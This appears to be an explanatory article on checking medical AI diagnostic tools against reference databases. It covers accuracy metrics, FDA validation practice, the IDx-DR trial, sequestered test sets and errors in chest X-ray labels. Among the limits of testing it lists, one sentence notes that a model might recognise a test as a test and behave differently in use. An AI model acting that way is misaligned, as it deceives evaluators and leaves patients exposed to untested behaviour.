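# Checking AI diagnostic tools against reference databases, and what the checks leave unproven about safety

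## What does it mean to check a diagnostic AI against a reference database?

An AI diagnostic tool is software that uses machine learning to detect, name, grade or prioritise a possible disease from patient data. The data may be a scan, a set of blood results, a stretch of DNA or a written case history. Before doctors rely on such a tool, its developers usually run it on a reference database, a collection of cases with recorded diagnoses, and count how often its answers match the record. Behind each recorded diagnosis stands a reference standard, the method that decided it, such as a biopsy, a few years of follow-up or a panel of experts. A draft guidance for manufacturers, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines the reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each case. (The FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, regulates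 medical devices.)

### The tools and their databases

Most of the tools that have reached the US market read images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 onwards. An image reader takes in an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns the name of a finding, usually with a probability. One long-serving database for this kind of tool is ChestX-ray8. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at the US National Institutes of Health took 108,948 frontal chest X-rays of 32,717 patients from their own hospital's archive. The team labelled the images by using software to search the radiologists' written reports for eight disease names, discarding mentions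 that the radiologist had negated or hedged. They wanted to know whether the scans and reports already in hospital archives could provide the very large numbers of examples that deep learning needs.

A risk score turns measurements such as age, blood results and vital signs into a probability of disease, and hospital records supply the cases for checking it. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-IV covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on ways of querying the database. The laboratory that produced it, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to give researchers access to records that hospitals keep in systems not designed for research.

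A genetic variant classifier rates how likely a change in a person's DNA is to cause disease. Developers often compare these ratings with ClinVar, a public archive that the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) opened in full in 2013. Laboratories and expert panels submit their own classifications of variants, with any evidence they have, so that others can re-evaluate them. According to NCBI's *What is ClinVar?*, NCBI doesn't curate the submissions or change a classification on its own initiative. A score against ClinVar therefore measures agreement with the submitters. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants*, a 2025 check of a Google DeepMind classifier on inherited eye diseases, states this limitation of its own results.

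Many genetic variants have no settled classification to check an AI tool against. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* filtered ClinVar in 2026 for well-supported entries on hereditary cancer and found 23,578 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants, 40,175 benign or likely benign variants, and 40,894 variants of uncertain significance. A check against ClinVar has to leave out the uncertain variants, although these are presumably the ones geneticists would most like help with.

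Language models that propose diagnoses from text are often tested on exam questions. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), Jin, Pan and colleagues at MIT introduced MedQA, a question set drawn from medical licensing exams and mock tests, with 12,723 questions in English. A typical question describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination, gives his history and urine results, and offers four possible causes. They wanted to encourage better question-answering software. The best method at the time got 36.7% of the US questions right, while guessing would get 25%. *MedMASLab* (2026), a benchmark for teams of medical AI agents, still includes MedQA, but newer tests come closer to a real work-up. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the model has to ask for each finding before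 giving a diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) uses 7,102 of the same journal's case conferences.

ChestX-ray8, MIMIC-IV, ClinVar and MedQA were built to advance research or share findings, not to test safety. That doesn't disqualify them, but it explains some of their gaps. For instance, every MedQA question includes the right answer among its options, while in a clinic the right diagnosis may not be among those being considered.

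### From matches to metrics

For a tool that gives a yes-or-no result, the whole comparison fits in a two-by-two table. Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, with a tool that correctly classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy.

| | Ill (100) | Healthy (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 90 true positives | 990 false positives |
| Tool clears | 10 false negatives | 8,910 true negatives |

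Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 8,910 of 9,900. Both figures come from the columns. A patient who has just had a positive result needs the positive predictive value, which comes from the top row. It is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 90 of 1,080, or 8.3%, so about 11 in 12 positive results are false.

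Now run the same tool on a test set of 10,000 cases, half of them ill. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 ill people and 500 of the 5,000 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value comes out at 90%. Nothing about the tool has changed. With *p* for the prevalence, the share of people who are ill, the general rule is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), who worked with the UK National Screening Committee's AI group, want developers to report predictive values at the prevalence found in UK screening, which the formula makes easy. They also point out that if a developer fills the test set with plainly ill and plainly healthy people, leaving out borderline patients, sensitivity and specificity themselves rise, and no formula can correct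 for this.

Many tools produce a number rather than a yes or no, so someone has to pick the decision threshold, the value at or above which a patient is flagged. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice is a medical one and should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Their example is ADNEX, a risk score that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, above which the patient gets a more extensive operation. At a threshold *t*, the number of false positives worth accepting for each true positive is (1 − *t*)/*t*, so a 10% threshold means accepting that nine women with benign tumours will have the bigger operation for every woman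 with cancer who does. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% (nineteen to one) to 40% (three to two) reasonable. Two hospitals using the same score could therefore have quite different sensitivities.

To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour.

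AUROC depends only on how a tool ranks patients, so it can stay high even when the tool's probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if ADNEX divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUROC would not change, but a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for the operation she needs. Detecting this error requires checking calibration, for example whether about 20% of the people given a score of 20% turn out to be ill. They also see no AUROC above which a model should be labelled "useful".

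### Where the cases come from

The value of these figures depends on where the cases came from. Developers build the tool with development data, which consist of training data to fit the model and tuning data to adjust it and choose between versions. Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning step "validation", which causes confusion. The FDA asks companies not to use the word that way and reserves it for objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. In medicine, then, validation means measuring a finished tool's performance on cases that were not used to build it.

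Internal test data come from the same source as the training data, but developers hold them back from training. Jin and colleagues split MedQA's English questions at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for tuning and 1,273 for testing. This guards against simple memorisation of the training cases, but not against much else. Three FDA statisticians, Chen, Lu and Simonetti, warn in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) that after a random split the test data resemble the training data "too well". Both sets reflect the same hospital, scanners and clinical habits, so the result tends to overstate the tool's performance.

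External validation tests a tool on patients from hospitals that supplied no development data. Van Calster and colleagues also count tests on patients from a later period at the same place. Chalkidou and colleagues note that this broader definition has a weakness in screening, because the same people come back every few years. A woman's old mammogram may be in the development data and her new one in the test set.

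*Anatomy-Structured Hierarchical MIL for Weakly-Supervised Thoracic Disease Detection in Chest X-rays* (September 2026) describes a model developed on 107,010 ChestX-ray8 images, split by patient, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for internal testing. The developers then tested whether the model could also locate disease in 354 images from a second hospital's archive. The internal data cover eight diseases, but the external set covers only pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). Claims about the other six diseases therefore still rest on one hospital, so it is worth checking which diseases are covered whenever a developer reports external results.

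Any check against an existing database is retrospective, meaning the patients' results are already on file when the tool runs. In a prospective study, researchers set the rules first and then enrol patients as they arrive, including those with blurred scans or missing records. Chen and colleagues prefer the prospective design. Where it isn't feasible, they suggest sampling an archive as if the study were prospective, with the sampling plan fixed before anyone unmasks the data. Usually the retrospective test comes first, and a prospective study may or may not follow.

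### Performance and safety

This kind of validation study estimates average performance on a set of cases. Safety assurance is a justified claim that a tool will not cause unacceptable harm in its intended use, including uncommon harm. *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), a report from a joint group of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), adopts a definition of safety as the acceptability of risks when weighed against benefits. By that definition, a test score alone can't establish safety, because someone also has to work out what could go wrong, how badly, how often, and how the patient benefits. The ITU report therefore makes testing on data one of four phases. It follows an assessment of the tool's purpose and possible harms, and precedes clinical studies and monitoring in use.

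Sensitivity is an average, so it leaves out which ill people the tool misses and why. In the screening example, the tool cleared ten ill people, and its sensitivity is 90% whether all ten have slow tumours that the next screening round will catch or aggressive ones. It is also 90% whether the misses fall at random or all ten people went through the same model of scanner. In the scanner case, the tool has a failure mode, a kind of case or condition in which it goes wrong repeatedly, and a hospital that owns only that scanner would probably miss more than 10% of its ill patients. This is why the FDA draft calls for results by subgroup. It covers risk assessment in a separate chapter, where manufacturers list hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", including misreading by users. Harm depends on people as well as on the tool. A false alarm does little harm if a radiologist dismisses it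 in five seconds, but it can do a lot if it leads to surgery.

The two claims are still related. If a tool misses half the cancers in a fair test, that alone shows it isn't safe for ruling out cancer. But concluding that a tool is safe because it scored well requires at least five assumptions.

1. The recorded answers are right. If the reference standard missed a tumour, a tool that finds it loses a point and a tool that repeats the mistake gains one.
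2. The cases resemble future patients. The images in ChestX-ray8 date from 1992 to 2015 and come from a single research hospital.
3. The score reflects the disease and not the test set. Doctors sometimes lay a ruler beside a suspected melanoma before they photograph it, and a model can learn to spot the ruler. If the test photographs have rulers too, the model scores well. Models may also have met the test cases during training. To prevent this, the organisers of *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, a 2025 comparison of variant classifiers, excluded every variant that already had a verdict in ClinVar or two other databases.
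4. Serious failures are common enough to appear. Chalkidou and colleagues warn that an ordinary run of consecutive patients may contain no examples of a rare pathology unless the sample is very large. The AlphaMissense check had a gap of this kind, because its selection rule shut out some of the rarest disease-causing variants.
5. The tool behaves in the test as it does in use. At a minimum, the version that the company sells has to be the version that it tested. A harder case is a model that responds to some signal absent from the test, or that recognises the test as a test.

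Errors in the records, unrepresentative patients and measures that happen to favour the tool all make the average wrong, and better data can in principle correct it. Rare failures and changed behaviour are harder to deal with, because the average can be correct for the cases in the database even when the database lacks the cases in which someone would be harmed.

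## How is a validation study run, step by step?

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software describes in some detail what the agency would like to see in a validation study. The guidance is a draft, which the FDA issued for comment on 7 January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations. But most of the advice is ordinary good practice for testing any diagnostic, so it works as a protocol whether or not the FDA finalizes it. Nearly every step helps prevent developers from overstating a tool's performance, which they often do unintentionally.

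### Planning the study

The developer first writes down the intended use: the disease, the patients, who will operate the tool, and whether a clinician will check the result. The rest of the design depends on this. If a radiologist will look at every scan anyway, the study should measure how well radiologists do with the tool, but if the tool will send patients home on its own, the study should measure the tool's own accuracy. Fixing the use first also prevents the developer from testing on whatever data are available and then choosing the use that suits the result.

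The next step is to set acceptance criteria. The FDA wants a finished protocol and statistical plan before the study begins, even when the cases are already in an archive. The plan specifies the main measures, the value each has to beat, and the number of cases needed to show this. Without a plan, someone who has seen the results can pick the measure, threshold or group of patients on which the tool happened to do best.

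A small study can produce a good measured value by luck, so the developer should also calculate a 95% confidence interval and check that its lower end meets the goal. The interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the goal is a sensitivity of 80% and the tool catches 85 of 100 ill people, the interval runs from about 76% to 91%, and the tool fails because the lower end is below 80%.

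The test should generally be an external validation, so that a tool fitted to one hospital's data doesn't get an inflated score. The FDA suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". This seems lenient, since three large teaching hospitals could easily own similar scanners, but the agency also recommends a mix of settings, such as an academic centre and a community hospital. A developer who uses foreign data should explain how the patients, disease prevalence and medical practice compare with those in the US.

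The developer then separates the test cases from everything used to build the tool. A test set is sequestered if the tool's developers cannot access it, ideally because an independent body holds it. Even without cheating, reusing test cases can inflate the results. If a team tries ten versions on the same cases and keeps the best, part of that version's lead is luck and will disappear with new patients.

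For the reference standard, the FDA asks how many clinicians decided the diagnoses, what qualifications and information they had, how much they disagreed, and how the study handled unclear cases. It also wants masking in both directions, so that the people who settle the diagnosis don't know the tool's answer and the people who operate the tool don't know the diagnosis. An expert who has seen the tool's answer may lean towards it, and the study would then partly compare the tool with itself.

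Last, the developer freezes the tool. The study should record which version ran on each patient, and the developer should explain any difference between the tested version and the one on sale. A small fix after the first hundred results may well improve the tool, but it turns those hundred cases into development data.

### Running the tool and working out the results

In a standalone test, the tool runs on every case without a clinician's help, and the researchers compare its output with the reference standard. They should process the test data only as the finished product would. If someone crops and brightens each image by hand first, the score no longer reflects the performance a hospital would get.

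Rejected images need particular care because leaving them out can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Many tools include a quality check that rejects poor images, and the FDA warns that some of these may be good pictures of difficult cases. Its example is a pair of phone apps for skin disease with identical diagnostic models, one of which has a stricter quality check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each app gets photographs of 100 ill people. The strict app rejects 20 and detects disease in 76 of the other 80, so its sensitivity is 95%. The lenient app accepts all 100 and detects the same 76 plus 8 of the 20 that the strict app rejected, so its sensitivity is 84%. The strict app looks better although it found fewer ill people. The FDA therefore recommends reporting how many cases the check rejected and recalculating the result as if the tool had got them all wrong, which would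 lower the strict app's sensitivity to 76%.

Confidence intervals can also come out too narrow if researchers count 200 eyes from 100 people as 200 separate cases. Whatever makes a photograph of one eye hard to read often affects the photograph of the other, so the two are not independent evidence. The FDA asks for methods that account for this, such as the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample and measures how much the result changes. For some tools, it also suggests a precision study, in which operators take repeated measurements of the same patient. Such a study could show, for example, whether a phone app's answer changes with the lighting.

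To look for groups or settings where the tool performs poorly, the researchers then break down the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, including the brand of camera. Unless the developer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA expects the study to include only "reasonable numbers" of people from it, not enough for a statistically firm result. For example, if a subgroup contains 20 ill people and the tool detects 18 of them, its sensitivity there is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. A subgroup this small can reveal a very large drop in sensitivity, but researchers would often miss a drop of ten percentage points.

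### What a reader study adds

In a reader study, clinicians read the same cases with and without the tool, and the researchers compare both sets of readings with the reference standard. Using the same cases ensures that neither condition has easier patients. Often several clinicians read every case, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad reader. This is called a multi-reader multi-case study. The FDA describes reader studies as the usual main evidence for imaging tools that help a clinician decide.

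A tool's standalone score doesn't show how much it will help radiologists, because that also depends on how they respond to its results. Suppose that, out of 100 cancers, radiologists find 80 alone and the tool flags 90, a sensitivity of 90%. Those 90 include 15 of the 20 that the radiologists miss. If the radiologists accept every flag and keep all their own findings, they find 95. But if they dismiss 10 of those 15 flags as false alarms, and drop 5 of their own correct findings because the tool had cleared the scan, they find 80, the same number as without the tool.

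The standalone test is still worth running because, if a reader study finds no benefit, the standalone result helps show whether the tool was weak or the clinicians ignored good advice. A reader study on archived cases is also somewhat artificial, since the readers know that nobody's treatment depends on their answer.

### A worked example: the IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. IDx-DR is a tool that looks for it in photographs of the retina. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore (*LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR) Pivotal Trial*). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study that led the FDA to authorise the tool as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

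The tool was intended to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Ordinary primary care staff would take the photographs, and no clinician would need to interpret them, so a standalone test was the natural design. The study excluded people who had had laser treatment of the retina. It also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so the results apply to people without symptoms.

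The team set the success criteria with advice from the FDA. The whole confidence interval, not just the measured value, had to be above 75% for sensitivity and above 77.5% for specificity. The team expected true values of about 85% and 82.5%, and calculated that it would need 149 people with the disease and 682 without.

Ten primary care practices across the US enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Partway through, the researchers began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed more cases of disease. This practice, called enrichment, changes the mix of patients, so the study plan already included a correction to the specificity.

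IDx, the company behind the tool, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was an IDx shareholder, director and employee. Those ties make the locking arrangements important. An outside contractor, CCR, locked the software before the study started. CCR also did the maintenance, held the images and results, and kept IDx from accessing either until the data were final.

For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set of pictures with different equipment. These covered more than twice as much of the retina as the tool's images and included a scan of its thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the tool's results. This was a more demanding comparison than an earlier laboratory study, in which experts graded the same images the software analysed and an almost identical version of the tool reached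 97% sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues think sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because of the wider photographs, and also because the camera operators were less practised and the patients less selected.

Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all the procedures. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the tool rejected the images of another 33 as too poor, which left 819 to analyse.

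| | More than mild retinopathy (198) | No or mild retinopathy (621) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 173 | 65 |
| Tool clears | 25 | 556 |

The raw sensitivity was 173 of 198, or 87.4%. The planned statistical model gave 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. Specificity was 90.7% after the correction for enrichment, with an interval from 88.3% to 92.7%. Both intervals lie above their respective limits of 75% and 77.5%, so the tool passed.

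In their abstract, Abràmoff and colleagues compare the results with endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity instead, and say the tool exceeded both. The whole interval for specificity is above 82.5%, but the interval for sensitivity starts more than three points below 85%, even though the measured value is above it. The trial is good evidence that the tool catches over 80% of such patients, but it doesn't establish that the tool catches over 85%.

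The interval on sensitivity is 9.4 points wide, about twice the width of the one on specificity. Although 900 people took part, only the 198 with the disease could contribute to sensitivity. The margin of error on a proportion *p* measured in *n* people is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.874 and *n* = 198, the margin is 4.6 percentage points either way. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin requires four times as many ill people, or about 3,600 participants at the trial's rate of recruitment. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the tool might miss between 88 and 182.

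For smaller groups the intervals are wider still. The tool flagged 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight, with an interval from 86.2% to 99.9%. The team found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, lens condition or site on sensitivity, but with only 25 missed cases to divide among those categories, only a large effect would have shown up. Every site used the same model of camera, so the team couldn't break down the results by equipment, and a clinic with a different camera can't use the trial to predict how well the tool will perform.

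Of the 73 people left out of the analysis, 47.9% had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10.4% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, although 46.6% of the excluded group were Black, compared with 28.2% of those analysed. As a worst case, the team assumed that the tool had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 76.7%, so the tool would still have passed.

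Ten of the 33 people whose images the tool rejected had the disease. Counting them as misses would give a sensitivity of 83.2% (173 of 208). That is rather harsh, since "insufficient quality" isn't a negative result, but someone at the clinic still has to act on it.

Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of standard. This suggests that the tool compares well with an eye examination, but those studies involved different patients, and the FDA asks in its draft for comparisons on the same patients.

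### Who can hold the test cases

In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Obermeyer (2025) urged the FDA to refocus its evaluations on how tools perform on representative data that is new to them. For such evaluations, someone has to keep the data from developers. A contractor such as CCR can do this for a single trial, but each new trial has to assemble its own set of patients.

A shared repository can serve many developers. Three US professional societies created the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) in August 2020 to speed up AI research on COVID-19. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) explains how MIDRC publishes about 80% of its data and withholds the rest. Software sorts each batch of new patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then randomly assigns about one in five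 from each group to the withheld part. A patient's later scans go to the same part as the first, so no patient has images in both.

Baughan and colleagues tried the method on 5,000 patients and found that it usually balanced the two parts better than a simple random split, but made no difference for the smallest groups. Of the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients in the sample, three or four would end up in the withheld part, too few for a useful subgroup result under any sampling method. Only 27 patients had an MRI scan, so on that evidence MIDRC suited X-ray and CT tools much better than MRI tools.

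To use the withheld data, a developer submits a finished tool for a stated task and population. MIDRC draws a matching sample, runs the tool in an isolated computing environment and reports summary figures without case-by-case results. Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* shows this report going to both the developer and the FDA. By February 2025, the repository had taken in 567,397 imaging studies and released 189,997.

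It is less clear how much weight the FDA would give such a report. Baughan and colleagues, some of whom work at the agency, thought a withheld database could bring tools into clinics faster if regulators accepted it. Around the same time, MIDRC (2023) was planning a mock FDA submission with the runner-up in one of its competitions.

In China, the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control (NIFDC), a state laboratory that tests medical devices, holds test sets. ITU's *Chinese practice of benchmarking* (2018) lists one eye dataset and one lung dataset as NIFDC's property. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes how NIFDC built a set of 6,327 retinal photographs from 11 hospitals, taken with more than 13 types of camera. NIFDC tested 47 ophthalmologists and hired the 15 who passed. Three of them graded each image independently, and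 a senior panel settled the disagreements and rechecked a sample of the rest.

NIFDC then ran algorithms from five developers on the same images, so their scores are directly comparable. Sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 80% to 86%, and specificity from 73% to 89%. All five algorithms caught at least 93% of the images with severe or more advanced disease, but only 64% to 75% of those with moderate disease, the mildest grade that calls for a referral. The algorithm with the best overall accuracy correctly classified only 56% of the images with mild disease as not needing a referral, while the other four did so for at least 88%. A clinic that sees many mild cases might reasonably prefer one of the others.

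The set includes no pictures from community clinics, where screening often happens, and few from handheld cameras. Wang and colleagues present the work as a demonstration that could inform technical standards. China's regulator later issued one, in 2024, for datasets of diabetic retinopathy photographs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it as the country's first specialised standard for evaluating such data.

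Private companies also offer independent testing. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, certifies firms that validate algorithms and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure matters because these firms can have close ties to the organizations they work with. For example, the Mount Sinai health system both works with and invests in BeeKeeperAI, one of these firms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

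Another option is to leave the data where they are. With MedPerf, a platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, the developer packages the tool in a portable container and sends it to several data sources for testing. This makes it easier to include hospitals that can't share patient records, but each hospital then has to establish its own reference diagnoses to a common standard.

### What STARD-AI asks authors to disclose

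Outsiders can check these steps only if the authors report them. STARD is a long-standing checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy, and STARD-AI extends it to AI tools. The EQUATOR Network's catalogue entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, dates the extension to September 2025. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol, paraphrases all 40 STARD-AI items. Many are unchanged from the 2015 version of STARD, including masking, a diagram of how participants moved through the study, the treatment of unclear results, the two-by-two table and confidence intervals.

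Fourteen items or sub-items are new. Several concern where the data came from, who labelled them and with what expertise, which devices captured them, and how the authors processed them. Authors should also explain how the tool was built and tested, with sample sizes, and who is meant to use it. They should compare the mix of disease in their data with that in the intended patients, and describe how any external test set differs from the development data. Other new items cover analysis of errors and bias, commercial interests, access to data and code, and whether anyone can audit the tool's stored outputs.

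Much of this is in the IDx-DR paper, which came out seven years earlier. It includes the participant diagram, masking, intervals and financial interests, and states that the source code is not available. That would still be acceptable under STARD-AI, because authors need only disclose restrictions, not remove them. An honest answer to an item may also contain little information. For the item on how the tools were developed, *AUDIT-AI*, a study of commercial software that detects AI-written text, reports that the vendors don't disclose this.

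## How often are the database's answers wrong?

Every score in a validation study depends on the assumption that the recorded diagnosis is correct. How reasonable that assumption is depends mostly on where the diagnosis came from, because some of the usual sources are much more reliable than others.

### Sources of a recorded diagnosis

The strongest source for the database's answers is usually what later happened to the patient. If a mammogram looked clear but doctors found a breast cancer a year later, whoever keeps the database can correct the record. But outcomes take years to collect, and treatment can change them. A biopsy is quicker and examines the tissue itself, though the needle can miss a tumour. A biopsy can also confirm a cancer that would never have harmed the patient, so even a correct result doesn't always mean that finding the cancer helped.

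Expert panels come next, and for some diseases nothing stronger is available. Chalkidou and colleagues note that the reference standard for diabetic retinopathy is always a human grader. Digital Diagnostics argues that a specialist reading centre, like the one in its IDx-DR trial, is more objective than a group of ordinary clinicians. A panel helps because individual experts often disagree. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the patients' histories. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) but only 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). If only one of them had labelled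 the X-rays, the atelectasis labels would have depended heavily on which one.

A single reader is a weaker source than a panel. Single radiologists labelled the studies in MURA, a Stanford collection of about 40,000 arm and shoulder X-rays, marking each one normal or abnormal while writing their routine reports. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, re-read 714 of the studies. Judged against this second reading, the original labels were correct for 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases with worn joints. Some of that gap may come from different ideas about how much wear counts as abnormal, which MURA's creators didn't specify.

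Labels that software extracts from radiologists' written reports are the least reliable common source of a database's answers. The radiologist may have left out a finding, or the software may misread the report. Most large public chest X-ray databases rely on such labels.

### Audits of chest X-ray labels

Oakden-Rayner also checked ChestX-ray14, a later version of ChestX-ray8 with 14 findings instead of eight. The audit covered 50 images for each label, and a label counted as correct if the finding was at all plausible on the image. The database's creators had instead tested their software by comparing its labels with the text of reports from another collection.

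| Label | Correct according to the image | Correct according to report text |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 80% | 99% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 93% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | not tested |

Most of the emphysema labels were wrong because the word has two meanings. In 86% of the images with that label, the patient had air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), not the lung disease. With one reader and 50 images, each of the other figures has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points.

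Two newer audits found serious problems in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, and Stanford's CheXpert, both of which researchers still use heavily. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each database, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the database. For lung cancer in MIMIC-CXR, one agreed with 15% and the other with 30%. At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those cases the written report supported the radiologist. The labeling software had probably misread most of these reports, for instance turning "no pneumonia" into pneumonia. Because the sample gave rare labels as much weight as common ones, the overall figures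 aren't error rates for the whole databases. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, studied findings that the labels leave out. Their radiologists confirmed an enlarged heart in 1,080 MIMIC-CXR studies, but the database's labels recorded it in only 14. Of the 1,066 that the labels missed, 979 had the label "No Finding", and only 55 of the reports explicitly denied that the heart was enlarged. This is probably because a radiologist looking for pneumonia may not mention a heart that has been large for years. The study deliberately included similar numbers of enlarged and normal hearts and left out intensive-care patients, so it can't give a rate for the whole database. When the labels did record an enlarged heart, they were right 14 times out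 of 16 in this study, and 16 or 19 times out of 20 according to Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists. A label recording an enlarged heart is therefore fairly good evidence of one, but you can infer very little from its absence.

A report may be right even when radiologists reading the images disagree with it. In the Cambridge study, the reports lacked 59% of the findings that the radiologists recorded from the images, and the radiologists rejected 40% of the findings in the reports. But the doctor who wrote the report knew the patient's history and may have had good reason for the diagnosis. The choice of labels also affected which tool looked best. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the model that ranked first on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels.

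### When the errors are unrelated to the tool

Suppose the reference standard misclassifies some patients, but the tool is no more likely to err on them than on others with the same true condition. Let Se and Sp be the tool's true sensitivity and specificity, Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference standard, and *p* the prevalence.

The people whom the database records as ill fall into two groups. Some really are ill, and they make up *p* · Seᵣ of everyone tested. The rest are healthy people with a wrong diagnosis, who make up (1 − *p*)(1 − Spᵣ). The tool flags a share Se of the ill group and a share 1 − Sp of the healthy group. Its apparent sensitivity is the number it flags in both groups divided by the size of both groups:

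Apparent sensitivity = [*p* · Se · Seᵣ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)(1 − Spᵣ)] / [*p* · Seᵣ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Spᵣ)]

Suppose a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% is tested on 20,000 people, 5% of whom are ill, against a reference standard with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The reference standard records 900 of the 1,000 ill people as ill, but also wrongly records 380 of the 19,000 healthy people as ill. The tool flags 855 of the 900 and 19 of the 380, so its apparent sensitivity is 874 out of 1,280, or about 68%. Even a perfect tool would appear to have a sensitivity of only about 70%.

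The entire drop in apparent sensitivity comes from healthy people whom the reference standard records as ill. Without those errors, the tool's apparent sensitivity would have been 95%, even though the reference standard missed a tenth of the ill people. A small false-positive rate has such a large effect here because healthy people outnumber ill people by 19 to one. In a test set where half the people are ill, the same tool and reference standard would give an apparent sensitivity of 93%.

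Such errors make a good tool look worse than it is. This can delay a useful product, but the developer at least has a strong incentive to investigate.

### When the tool makes the same mistakes

Errors that the tool shares with the database are more dangerous because they count as correct answers. In the example above, a tool that reproduced the reference standard exactly would miss 100 ill people and raise 380 false alarms, but its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%. The perfect tool would look much worse, with a measured sensitivity of 70%.

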